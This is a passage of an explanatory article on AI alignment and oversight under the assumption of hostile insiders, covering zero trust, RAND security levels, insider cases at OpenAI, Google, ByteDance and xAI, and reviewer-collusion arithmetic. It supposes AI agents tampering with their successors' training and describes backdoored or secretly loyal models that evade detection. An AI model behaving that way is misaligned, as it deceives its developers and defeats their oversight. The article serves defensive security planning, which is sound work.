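# Designing AI Alignment and Oversight on the Assumption of Hostile Insiders

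## What it means to assume hostile insiders

AI alignment means making an AI model behave as its developer intends, and oversight means checking that it does. Both depend on insiders, who are the people, and now also the AI agents, with authorised access to a developer's systems, data or premises. Insiders choose the training examples, run the tests and read the monitoring logs. If one of them works for somebody else, the developer may release a model that serves an outsider's purpose even though it passed its tests.

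A developer can plan for hostile insiders by presuming that some are already present and asking which safeguards would still work. Security engineers call the general approach "assume breach" and design each system as if an attacker were already inside. Banks, armies and software companies have done this for years. AI developers face an extra difficulty because a hostile insider can alter what a model learns, and nobody can find the alteration by reading the finished model the way a programmer can find a changed line by reading code.

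### From raw data to a released model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. The training pipeline is the data, code, computation and saved copies that produce those weights, and many people work on it.

| Stage | What happens | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Engineers gather web pages, public code, purchased datasets and text written by other models, then filter it all | Data engineers, authors of the filters, data vendors, anyone who can publish on the web |
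| Pre-training | The model learns to predict trillions of tokens (word fragments), while the system saves snapshots called checkpoints | Training and infrastructure engineers, data-centre staff |
| Post-training | Worked examples, preference ratings, reward signals and written principles shape the model's behaviour | Alignment researchers, labelling contractors, AI models that write or grade examples |
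| Evaluation | Teams test what the model can do and how it behaves | Test authors, staff who run the tests, AI graders, outside testers |
| Release | Engineers copy the weights to servers and add standing instructions and safety filters | Deployment engineers, the people who approve the release |

Inside access matters most for alignment data, which are the examples, ratings, reward signals and principles used in post-training. An outsider can plant text on the web and hope that it ends up in a pre-training set. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will get past the filters, whereas an insider can read the filters first. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so an attacker generally needs an insider to reach them, although users can also influence a model if the company trains it on their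 thumbs-up ratings. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet and not from colleagues.

### Who the hostile insider might be

The most familiar hostile insider is an employee recruited by an outsider. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in the hiring process among the ways to gain inside access. Other employees become hostile without being recruited. In *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, Steve Kelly draws on two decades at the FBI to describe people who pass vetting honestly and change later, after money trouble, a failing relationship or a growing dislike of what they see inside the organisation. Some act from ideology and want no payment.

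Contractors and suppliers have access without being on the payroll. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) gives an early example. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus, which gave him access to their clients' passwords. A crime ring offered him $60 per credit report. The thefts continued for two years after he left, affected about 30,000 people, and were discovered only when a customer of one bureau noticed odd bills. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a company that sells labelled training examples.

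Executives are harder to guard against than their staff. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the review meant to catch them. Junior engineers have a different advantage, because they work directly with the data and weights and few people watch them.

Hostile insiders also include people who use a loyal employee's stolen credentials, because the two look the same to the system.

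AI agents are the newest kind of insider. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025 (cited in Banerjee and Aarne). An agent with that much access could be hostile because training gave it goals its developer did not want, and it might then tamper with its successor's training. An attacker could also poison the agent or trick it into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. Writing in *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on defending AI data centres against states, argues that developers should treat their own models as "novel types of insider threats".

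The term "compromised insider" covers all of these, including the loyal engineer whose password someone else is using. Motive matters a good deal for hiring and deterrence, but the design of a system should depend on what the compromised account can do.

### How many, and with what access

Designers who assume hostile insiders need to specify how many insiders are compromised and what each of them can access. The assumption that some insiders may be hostile is too vague to design around on its own.

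Suppose that at most *k* of a developer's insiders are compromised. The attacker then has their combined access, which covers everything any of them can read, change or approve. The developer does not know which insiders are compromised, so a safeguard has to hold against every possible group of up to *k* insiders. Under this assumption, the developer can rely on a claim such as "nobody secretly changed the alignment data" only if no such group could both make the change and hide it.

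The number of reviewers needed on a panel depends on *k*, the number who may be hostile. Suppose a change to the data requires *m* approvals from a panel of *n* reviewers. To stop a bad change, *m* must be larger than *k*, so that at least one honest reviewer has to approve it. To let good changes through when the hostile reviewers refuse to approve them, *m* can be at most *n* − *k*, the number of honest reviewers. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*k* + 1. One hostile reviewer therefore requires a panel of three with two approvals, and two require a panel of five with three approvals.

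If everyone is hostile, *k* equals *n* and no value of *m* works. Adding reviewers doesn't help, so the developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as hardware that signs a record of which program ran, an external auditor, or a copy of the data that staff cannot reach. This costs much more than spreading power among staff, which is the design that follows from assuming one hostile insider. It also relies on whoever built the hardware and whoever employs the auditor, so "everyone is hostile" always means everyone within a specified group. The people, machines and records that must be trustworthy for a claim to hold are its trusted base.

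A developer can sensibly assume by default that someone in the company is hostile, but assuming that everyone is hostile usually looks paranoid. If one person in a thousand were hostile, to use an invented rate, a company of a thousand people would have about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. The chance that two particular reviewers were both hostile would be one in a million, provided the two cases were independent. They would no longer be independent if an intelligence service found out who the reviewers were and competently set about recruiting both, and the stronger assumption would then look less paranoid.

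Counting insiders is also misleading when some have more access than others. An administrator who can rewrite the approval software can in effect sign for every reviewer, so *k* = 1 is enough to defeat the panel. An honest reviewer's signature protects the data only if the reviewer can recognise a bad change, which is far from certain when the change is a batch of harmless-looking training examples.

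### Assume breach and zero trust

The practice of assuming hostile insiders predates AI. For decades companies defended their networks with a strong perimeter and let anyone who had passed it move around freely. In 2004 an industry group called the Jericho Forum began to argue against relying on the perimeter, and in 2010 Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the alternative zero trust. He based his argument on insiders like Cummings and a payroll employee who put former staff back on the books and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. Kindervag complained that security teams liked to repeat "trust but verify" but didn't verify.

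Three months later, Debora Plunkett, who was responsible for defending national security networks at the National Security Agency (NSA), made the same point in a speech reported by Fox News. WikiLeaks had begun publishing American diplomatic cables, and an army private was in custody as the suspected source. Plunkett said the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in".

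The standard definition of zero trust comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions on each request for access "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should grant the least privilege, or only the permissions that the task requires. A policy engine assesses each request based on who is asking, the device they are using, its condition and past behaviour. A separate enforcement point then opens or closes the connection. The paper compares the older approach to an airport where passengers can wander the whole terminal after one security check. Zero trust puts the check as close as possible to each gate.

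NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) lists "assume breach" as a guiding principle and describes two relevant cases. In the first, a thief uses an employee's password from an unknown laptop and is blocked because the device fails a separate check. In the second, the attacker is an authorised user. Segmented networks and narrow permissions limit how far that person gets, and monitoring helps detect them sooner, but the NSA concedes that some compromise still occurs. The principle remains official policy. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) restates it and applies the same continuous checks to devices and other "non-person entities" as to people.

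Zero trust governs who may do what, but it offers much less protection against a person who does, with bad intent, exactly what their job allows. Rose and colleagues give the example of a compromised human resources employee, who can still open the employee database. Similarly, an engineer whose job is to edit alignment data can pass every identity check and then write a poisoned example. The least-privilege rule usefully keeps that engineer away from the weights and the release servers, but someone still has to examine the example itself.

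Banerjee and Aarne extend the idea to the model itself. Under what researchers call AI control, a developer treats a model's output as untrusted even after the model has passed all its tests, and continues to monitor and restrict the model in use.

### Theft and tampering

Security textbooks divide the field into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing secret or unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). For an AI developer, the typical confidentiality failure is theft of the model's weights, and the typical integrity failure is somebody altering the model without the developer's knowledge.

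Most of the work so far concerns theft, and the best-known framework covers nothing else. RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that a system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

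Insiders are outside the threat model until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3 the developer cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that prevents copying, requires several people to approve sensitive actions, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some thought the weights could be secure only if it fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut neither feasible nor necessary. A state that has recruited an employee is a more capable opponent than the disgruntled individual of SL3, since each level of attacker has all the means of those below it. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards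 SL3.

RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. Weights contain the whole value of an expensive training run in one object, which a thief can use at little cost and without restrictions. They are also comparatively easy to defend, because the files run to terabytes and few people need to read them in full, whereas developers scrape or buy much of their training data and never fully control it. Both reasons are sound, and companies also have a commercial reason to focus on theft, since they know what they lose when their weights are stolen but may keep selling a tampered model without realizing anything is wrong.

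Defences against theft only partly protect against tampering. Requiring approval from several people helps against both threats, but a cap on how much data can leave the building won't stop an insider from bringing in a few small files. Secrecy can even work against integrity. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work on data filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole, but admit that this concentrates power in the few people who do. They also found no equivalent of RAND's security levels for measuring integrity.

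### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The model may simply perform worse, which ordinary performance tests tend to reveal. A model that works well and also serves the attacker's goals is more worrying.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might normally write sound programs but add a subtle security flaw when it encounters naming conventions peculiar to American government contractors. A tester who never used those conventions would not see the flaw.

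A secret loyalty is a tendency to advance a particular actor's interests that has been intentionally installed in a model and not disclosed. It may not need a trigger. Suppose civil servants use a company's model to draft policy papers, and the company's chief executive has arranged for it to favour whatever benefits that executive. Each paper might be defensible on its own. If the slant were crude and constant, an evaluator could find it by asking the model many questions on the same subject. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model that can plan on its patron's behalf and change its behaviour to avoid detection. They judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness and independence to do this, but that later ones might soon have both. They add that an attacker could create such a model with the same poisoned data that installs a simple backdoor today.

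## Insider cases at AI companies so far

Since 2023, at least four AI companies have publicly accused an insider of stealing their secrets or tampering with their systems. A jury has convicted one of the accused, a former Google engineer. A former OpenAI engineer denies the charge against him and has not stood trial. Most public information about the cases at ByteDance and xAI comes from the companies themselves.

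### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for listening devices found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, encrypted and able to send out data in a way meant to evade monitoring. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

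On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI fired him the same day. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the complaint against Alfozan. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him going in and looking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing his wallet,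 identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI says that in late September he used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders.

The filmed visit took place on 5 October, five days after the search team had found the device. Some later reports say the footage shows him planting it, which does not fit this timeline. Forlini treats the visit as a further security failure, because OpenAI said that before the arrest it had restricted his access to systems and parts of the office. But the company may have let him come back, since it was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI and the new camera produced some of the best evidence in the case.

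If the allegations are true, Alfozan attacked confidentiality, and he did much of it with an ordinary employee's access. His job gave him access to the building and to an internal AI tool, which he allegedly asked about meeting rooms, their calendars, and which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

In November, prosecutors added allegations that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, cites a filing in which investigators describe dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. The recorder was in place only from around 28 September to the 30th, so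 it seems unlikely to account for all of them, and other recording had probably gone unnoticed. In October, before the new allegations, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. The allegation about confidential documents doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, since such documents need not be any of those things.

His reason for wanting the recordings is unproven. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors have left open whether he meant to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, and that the complaint does not allege spying. Much of the argument in court has been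 about whether he would flee. His lawyers say the family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia were for paternity leave and that he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He also had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the case, as it then stood, was not about spying, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day the Justice Department asked for the release to be revoked. A judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's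 *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

### What OpenAI's staff could already read

Some former employees were not surprised by the recorder. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026) draws on interviews with five people familiar with OpenAI's security. They said that staff had been raising concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

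OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Some employees also worried about research documents kept on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights or all of the company's code. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders as well as criminals and states. AsiaOne also reports that in August, before anyone found the recorder, the executive in charge of a new internal security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work.

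The five sources are anonymous, and both OpenAI and one of the five say the company has since restricted access to sensitive research. OpenAI's reply disputes how much the shared repository contained more than who could read it. Someone who can read the code can't necessarily change it unnoticed, but reading it would help them poison the training data if it included the data filters.

### The Google engineer who copied what he could read

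Linwei Ding had permission to open the files he stole. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account, including designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the Justice Department's indictment, during that time he discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

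Google has systems that look for data leaving its network, but they did not catch Ding at the time, who had converted the material into another format before uploading it. In December 2023 the company noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted what he had taken. Google discovered the earlier, much larger theft only when it searched his past network activity, after learning that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his start-up. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, which made him appear to be at work in the United States while he was abroad.

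In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with anything comparable.

Ding's case is the strongest evidence that a developer should plan for hostile insiders, because a jury heard his defence and rejected it. It also shows how easily one insider can get help from another. The colleague who used Ding's badge may have thought it was a favour and known nothing about the theft. But a security system that treated badge records and network records as independent checks on Ding would have relied on false badge records.

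### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

The ByteDance case is the clearest public example of an insider interfering with training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours on Chinese social media had claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. In November it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He has reportedly denied responsibility.

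ByteDance accused an intern of altering code to disrupt his colleagues' training jobs. Interns on a research team can normally run code on the team's shared computers. The alleged sabotage was an attack on integrity, and also on availability, since the jobs wasted computing time. The company said little in public about how it traced the trouble to him. Chinese press reports said he was angry about how the team allocated its computing resources, which would make him the kind of disgruntled employee that RAND places at its third security level. Making training fail is much easier than planting something in a model that trains successfully, but the case shows that a very junior person could interfere with a training run at a large AI company.

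In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before answering anyone) included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking for approval, and that xAI had reversed it.

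The second incident came three months later, on 14 May 2025, when Grok began telling users on X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said this person had circumvented its existing process for reviewing changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

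If xAI's account is accurate, both incidents were attacks on integrity, and they needed only the ability to edit a text file that the live product used. Users discovered both. There is some reason to doubt the company's explanation, because the first change protected its owner from criticism and the second took up a subject he had often posted about. A company in that position has an obvious interest in blaming an unnamed employee. If management approved the changes, the problem would be different, because the people who control the review process would be the ones it needs to restrain.

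### Hiring from intelligence services

AI companies have started to hire people who used to catch spies. According to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

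The companies have changed their buildings as well. Constantin reports turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, and a Meta building for AI research that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more such applicants. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

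All this is good evidence that the companies believe in the threat, since they are spending money and accepting inconvenience to counter it, but it is weaker evidence of how common hostile insiders are. A company has to warn investors about risks in a listing document whether or not those risks have done much damage yet, and a company that has just found a recorder behind a television will spend more on security however common hostile insiders are. Most of the reported measures also concern hiring and room access. They would help against another Ding or whoever planted the recorder, but less against an employee authorized to edit the training data.

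### Cases that nobody has found

The number of public cases cannot be used to estimate how often serious insider cases occur at AI companies, because nobody has a good estimate of the share that become public. Four public cases would be consistent with five in total if 80 per cent became public, and with a hundred if 4 per cent did. The share depends on whether companies notice incidents and whether they tell anyone. A company may prefer to dismiss someone quietly to avoid the publicity of a trial.

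The share probably also varies by type of attack. Stolen files can turn up in a rival's product or an investor presentation, and theft leaves traces in network records that a company can search later. The tampering cases became public after they caused obvious problems. ByteDance's training jobs were disrupted, and Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. An insider who added a subtle preference to a model that otherwise worked well would cause no such problems, so a lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence that this kind of attack hasn't happened than it is for theft.

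As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an insider training hidden behaviour into a frontier model. Insiders have stolen a developer's secrets and, according to the companies involved, disrupted training and altered a live chatbot's instructions. The argument for expecting the more serious attack, training in hidden behaviour, therefore rests on insiders' access and on experiments showing what poisoned data can do.

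The closest case is the February 2025 change to Grok, an undisclosed instruction that favoured a particular person and reached the public in a working product. Users could expose it because it was written in plain English in a prompt that they could get Grok to repeat. They could not have exposed a preference trained into the weights this way.

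## Limiting what any one person can change

An insider who trains a hidden preference into a model's weights may leave no sign that users could notice, so a developer has good reason to stop the change before it reaches a training run. The usual method is to set permissions so that no single account can make an important change. The techniques are old. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) advised employers to enforce least privilege and separation of duties, log what staff did online, and take extra care with system administrators.

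### Narrowing each account's access

Under least privilege, a contractor who rates answers cannot see the data filters, and a researcher who edits reward code cannot copy the weights. A developer can set tighter limits on more dangerous kinds of access. At its third security level, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. RAND chose those numbers to prevent theft. Someone who only wants to alter a model may need none of that access, so a developer would need separate limits on who can edit post-training code and data.

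Separate environments keep experiments away from the systems that train and serve real models. They might have confined the ByteDance intern's alleged sabotage to his own work. Google is going further with Zero Touch, which aims to remove direct human access to production systems. Engineers request changes through an automated tool that performs only predictable operations. Google expects this to reduce outages as well as attacks, which probably makes engineers more willing to accept it. Zero Touch requires extensive automation and a reliable system for collecting approvals.

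Access should also expire. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend ending sessions at least once a day, so that a thief who gets into an account soon has to sign in again. RAND also recommends that permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Otherwise, people who change teams keep their old access, and hostile insiders may add more. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) cites a study of computer sabotage in which most of the insiders had created ways into the system without their employers' knowledge.

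Compartments restrict what people can read, so that few insiders ever see the data filters.

Separation of duties gives different steps of a task to different people, so whoever writes a piece of code cannot also approve it or start the training run that uses it. Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve the same step. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing a training dataset, updating a data filter and releasing a model.

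### One change to post-training code

Post-training code includes the scripts that turn people's ratings of answers into a reward signal. An engineer editing one of these scripts might be fixing a bug, or might be a hostile insider adding a small bonus for answers that favour a particular company.

The engineer signs in with a physical security key from a company-managed laptop. The account can open this code because the engineer's team works on it, and that permission expires when the project ends. These checks would stop someone who had stolen the engineer's password, but they would not stop a hostile engineer.

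The engineer then edits a copy of the script and tries it on a small model in a development environment. The engineer's account is not permitted to change files on the real training computers, because a hostile engineer who could edit the script where it runs could skip the remaining steps.

Next, the engineer submits the change to the version control system, which stores every version of the code. SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting software against tampering, sets four levels of protection for this step. The first requires a version control system, the second a permanent history with signed records of each change, and the third automatic enforcement of the organisation's own rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the copy of the code that later steps use. Reviewers must see a readable comparison of the old and new versions,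 and they must approve the final version so that the author can't make further edits after approval. Moving approved code to a different branch requires a new review.

Automated tests check that the script still runs, but they are unlikely to detect that it now gives extra reward for praising one company, unless somebody thought to test for that. Reviewers therefore have to catch the change. In a careful design, the system assigns the reviewers and chooses only engineers who understand reward code. RAND would also have security staff review sensitive actions, and accepts that this may cause a significant delay.

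The arrangement fails if anyone can bypass it. RAND warns about "force submit" commands, which submit a change without approval, and about other tools that give direct access to the same files. If xAI's account of the second Grok incident is right, an employee bypassed the company's review process.

Once the reviewers approve, the version control system merges the change and signs a record of who wrote it, who approved it and when. SLSA allows an organisation to remove something from the history only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to do so. A member of a different team, who can't edit the script, then starts the training run with a tool that accepts code only from the protected branch. The engineer who edited the script can't start the run.

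Each step also adds an entry to a log. Administrators run the computers that hold the log, so they could normally delete entries about themselves. RAND therefore calls for logs that accept new entries but allow no edits. One way to build such a log is to send every entry immediately to a second system run by a different team. Each entry can also include a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if that entry changes. An administrator who altered an old entry would have to recompute all the later hashes, and the last one would no longer match the other team's copy. An administrator could still switch logging off for an hour, so the second team needs an alarm for gaps in the log.

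A hostile engineer can still succeed by writing a change that looks reasonable to both reviewers. They can also change the examples the code reads instead of the code itself, so those examples need their own records.

### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose that 50 engineers can review this code and that two of them are compromised and working together. The system draws two approvers at random. The first is compromised with probability 2/50, and if so the second is compromised with probability 1/49. The probability that both are compromised is therefore

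2/50 × 1/49 = 1/1,225.

This is the risk if the bad change comes from somebody outside the group, such as a contractor. But an attacker who controlled two engineers would probably have one of them write the change. If the system then draws a single approver from the other 49 engineers, the chance of drawing the accomplice is 1/49, or about 2 per cent. This is 25 times as high as before, because only one draw now has to pick an accomplice.

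The fourth level of SLSA permits this weaker arrangement, since the author counts as one of the two trusted people. It also doesn't specify who picks the reviewer. In ordinary software work, the author often does, because the author knows who understands the code. A compromised author would pick the accomplice, raising the probability from 1/49 to 1. Every change would still involve two people, but the review would offer no protection against this pair. Random assignment also fails if authors can withdraw and resubmit a request until the accomplice is assigned, so the system should send a resubmitted change back to the same reviewer.

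With a second independent approver, three people must agree to each change. Only two engineers are compromised, so at least one honest engineer would have to approve a bad change. If three were compromised, the author's chance of drawing both accomplices as approvers would be 2/49 × 1/48, or 1 in 1,176. With a single approver, the author would need to draw only one accomplice, and the chance would be about 1 in 25.

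All this assumes that honest reviewers catch every bad change, which they don't. Let *c* be the probability that an honest reviewer approves a bad change, through haste or because the change is well disguised. Return to the case of a compromised author with one accomplice among the other 49 engineers. With one randomly drawn approver, the bad change gets through with probability

1/49 + (48/49)*c*.

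With two approvers who judge separately, the probability is

(2/49)*c* + (47/49)*c*².

The first term covers draws that include the accomplice, where only one honest reviewer has to slip up. The second covers draws of two honest reviewers, where both have to slip up.

| Chance that an honest reviewer approves a bad change | Bad change passes one approver | Bad change passes two approvers |
|---|---|---|
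| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 26.0% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 81.4% |

When honest reviewers miss one bad change in five, about nine-tenths of the risk with a single approver comes from their mistakes and a tenth from collusion, so a developer that worried mainly about collusion would be working on the smaller problem. A second approver adds very little if reviewers miss 90 per cent of bad changes, which is roughly what happens when people approve whatever a colleague sends them. A second approver also doesn't help if that person sees the first approval and approves the change without reading it, because the change then has to get past only one reviewer.

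An author who chooses the reviewers can pick careless ones, and may know who they are. The attacker can also try again after a rejection, because the reviewer may mistake the bad change for an ordinary bug and send it back to be fixed. Even with perfectly careful reviewers, a 1-in-49 chance of success on each attempt becomes a slightly better than even chance of at least one success after 34 attempts, unless somebody notices that one engineer keeps making the same kind of mistake.

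Nobody outside a company can know its value of *c*, and the company may not know it either. It could find out by planting bad changes and counting how many get through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters in a similar way, by feeding them samples known to be malicious and seeing whether the filters catch them.

### Two-person rules in nuclear and intelligence work

The American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know enough about the task to notice when the other does something wrong. A code reviewer who approves a change without understanding it would not meet that standard. For land-based missiles, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all, and a launch normally takes crews in two separate control centres. The rule restrains the crews,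 but the president can still order a launch alone. AI companies have a similar problem with executives who can override controls.

Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies in which protection against insiders failed. In one case, the two-person rule worked as designed: in 2004, the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves who knew which managers they needed took both men's families hostage, made the men help, and left with £26 million. If a system draws reviewers at random from a large group, an attacker cannot know in advance whom to threaten or bribe, which is another reason to let the system choose them.

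Conspiracies among insiders also seem to be more common than security managers expect. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded sites, about 10 per cent of which involved more than one insider. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, most called a single hostile insider a highly credible threat and none said the same of a group. The database includes only discovered crimes, mostly ordinary theft, so the 10 per cent figure is a poor guide to the rate at AI companies. It is still high enough that a developer should plan for hostile insiders working together as well as alone.

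A second checker can make the first less careful. Before Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, FBI-led task forces in San Diego and Washington both knew he had been writing to a suspected terrorist. Each office believed the other was watching his later messages, but neither was. A code reviewer can easily make the same mistake about a second reviewer, particularly a more senior one.

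False alarms have a similar effect. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors and had time to hammer on the wall of the storage building before anyone came. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. Reviewers who receive forty harmless changes a day are in a similar position to those guards.

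Y-12 also shows how an organisation can make its own tests unreliable. Until 2003 the company that guarded the site earned top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Investigators later found that managers had been telling the guards which buildings the attackers would target, up to three weeks ahead. A developer that plants bad changes to test its reviewers would have to hide them from the reviewers' managers too.

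Bunn and Sagan looked for failures, so we cannot tell from their cases how often two-person rules succeed. The rules may have deterred many thefts. The cases are more useful as a list of things to check.

The NSA provides a better-documented example because outsiders audited it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. According to Shlegeris in *Control & Computer Security*, Snowden had asked colleagues for passwords to systems he could not open, saying he needed them for his work. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking co-workers. Kelly replied that sharing a password would no longer be enough, because government systems now require a second proof of identity. That is an improvement, but a colleague who would share a password might also approve a sign-in request if asked.

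After the leak, the NSA began 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures and found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited. The NSA had not known how many people had privileged access before the leak, and it no longer had the spreadsheet that had listed them. It made many of these users reapply for access, reported the result as a reduction, and then let the number rise. According to Government Executive (2017), the agency had failed to carry out three of the seven measures effectively: monitoring privileged users, cutting their number, and cutting the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

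The NSA said it had made extensive progress in a short time and called this "a good news story". It had made some progress, but in 2019, six years after the Snowden leak, Defense One reported that the agency's own inspector general was still finding data centres without proper two-person controls. Few organisations have had a stronger motive to get these controls right. When an AI company announces that it requires two people for sensitive changes, outsiders should want to know who has tested whether the requirement is enforced.

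### What the controls cost

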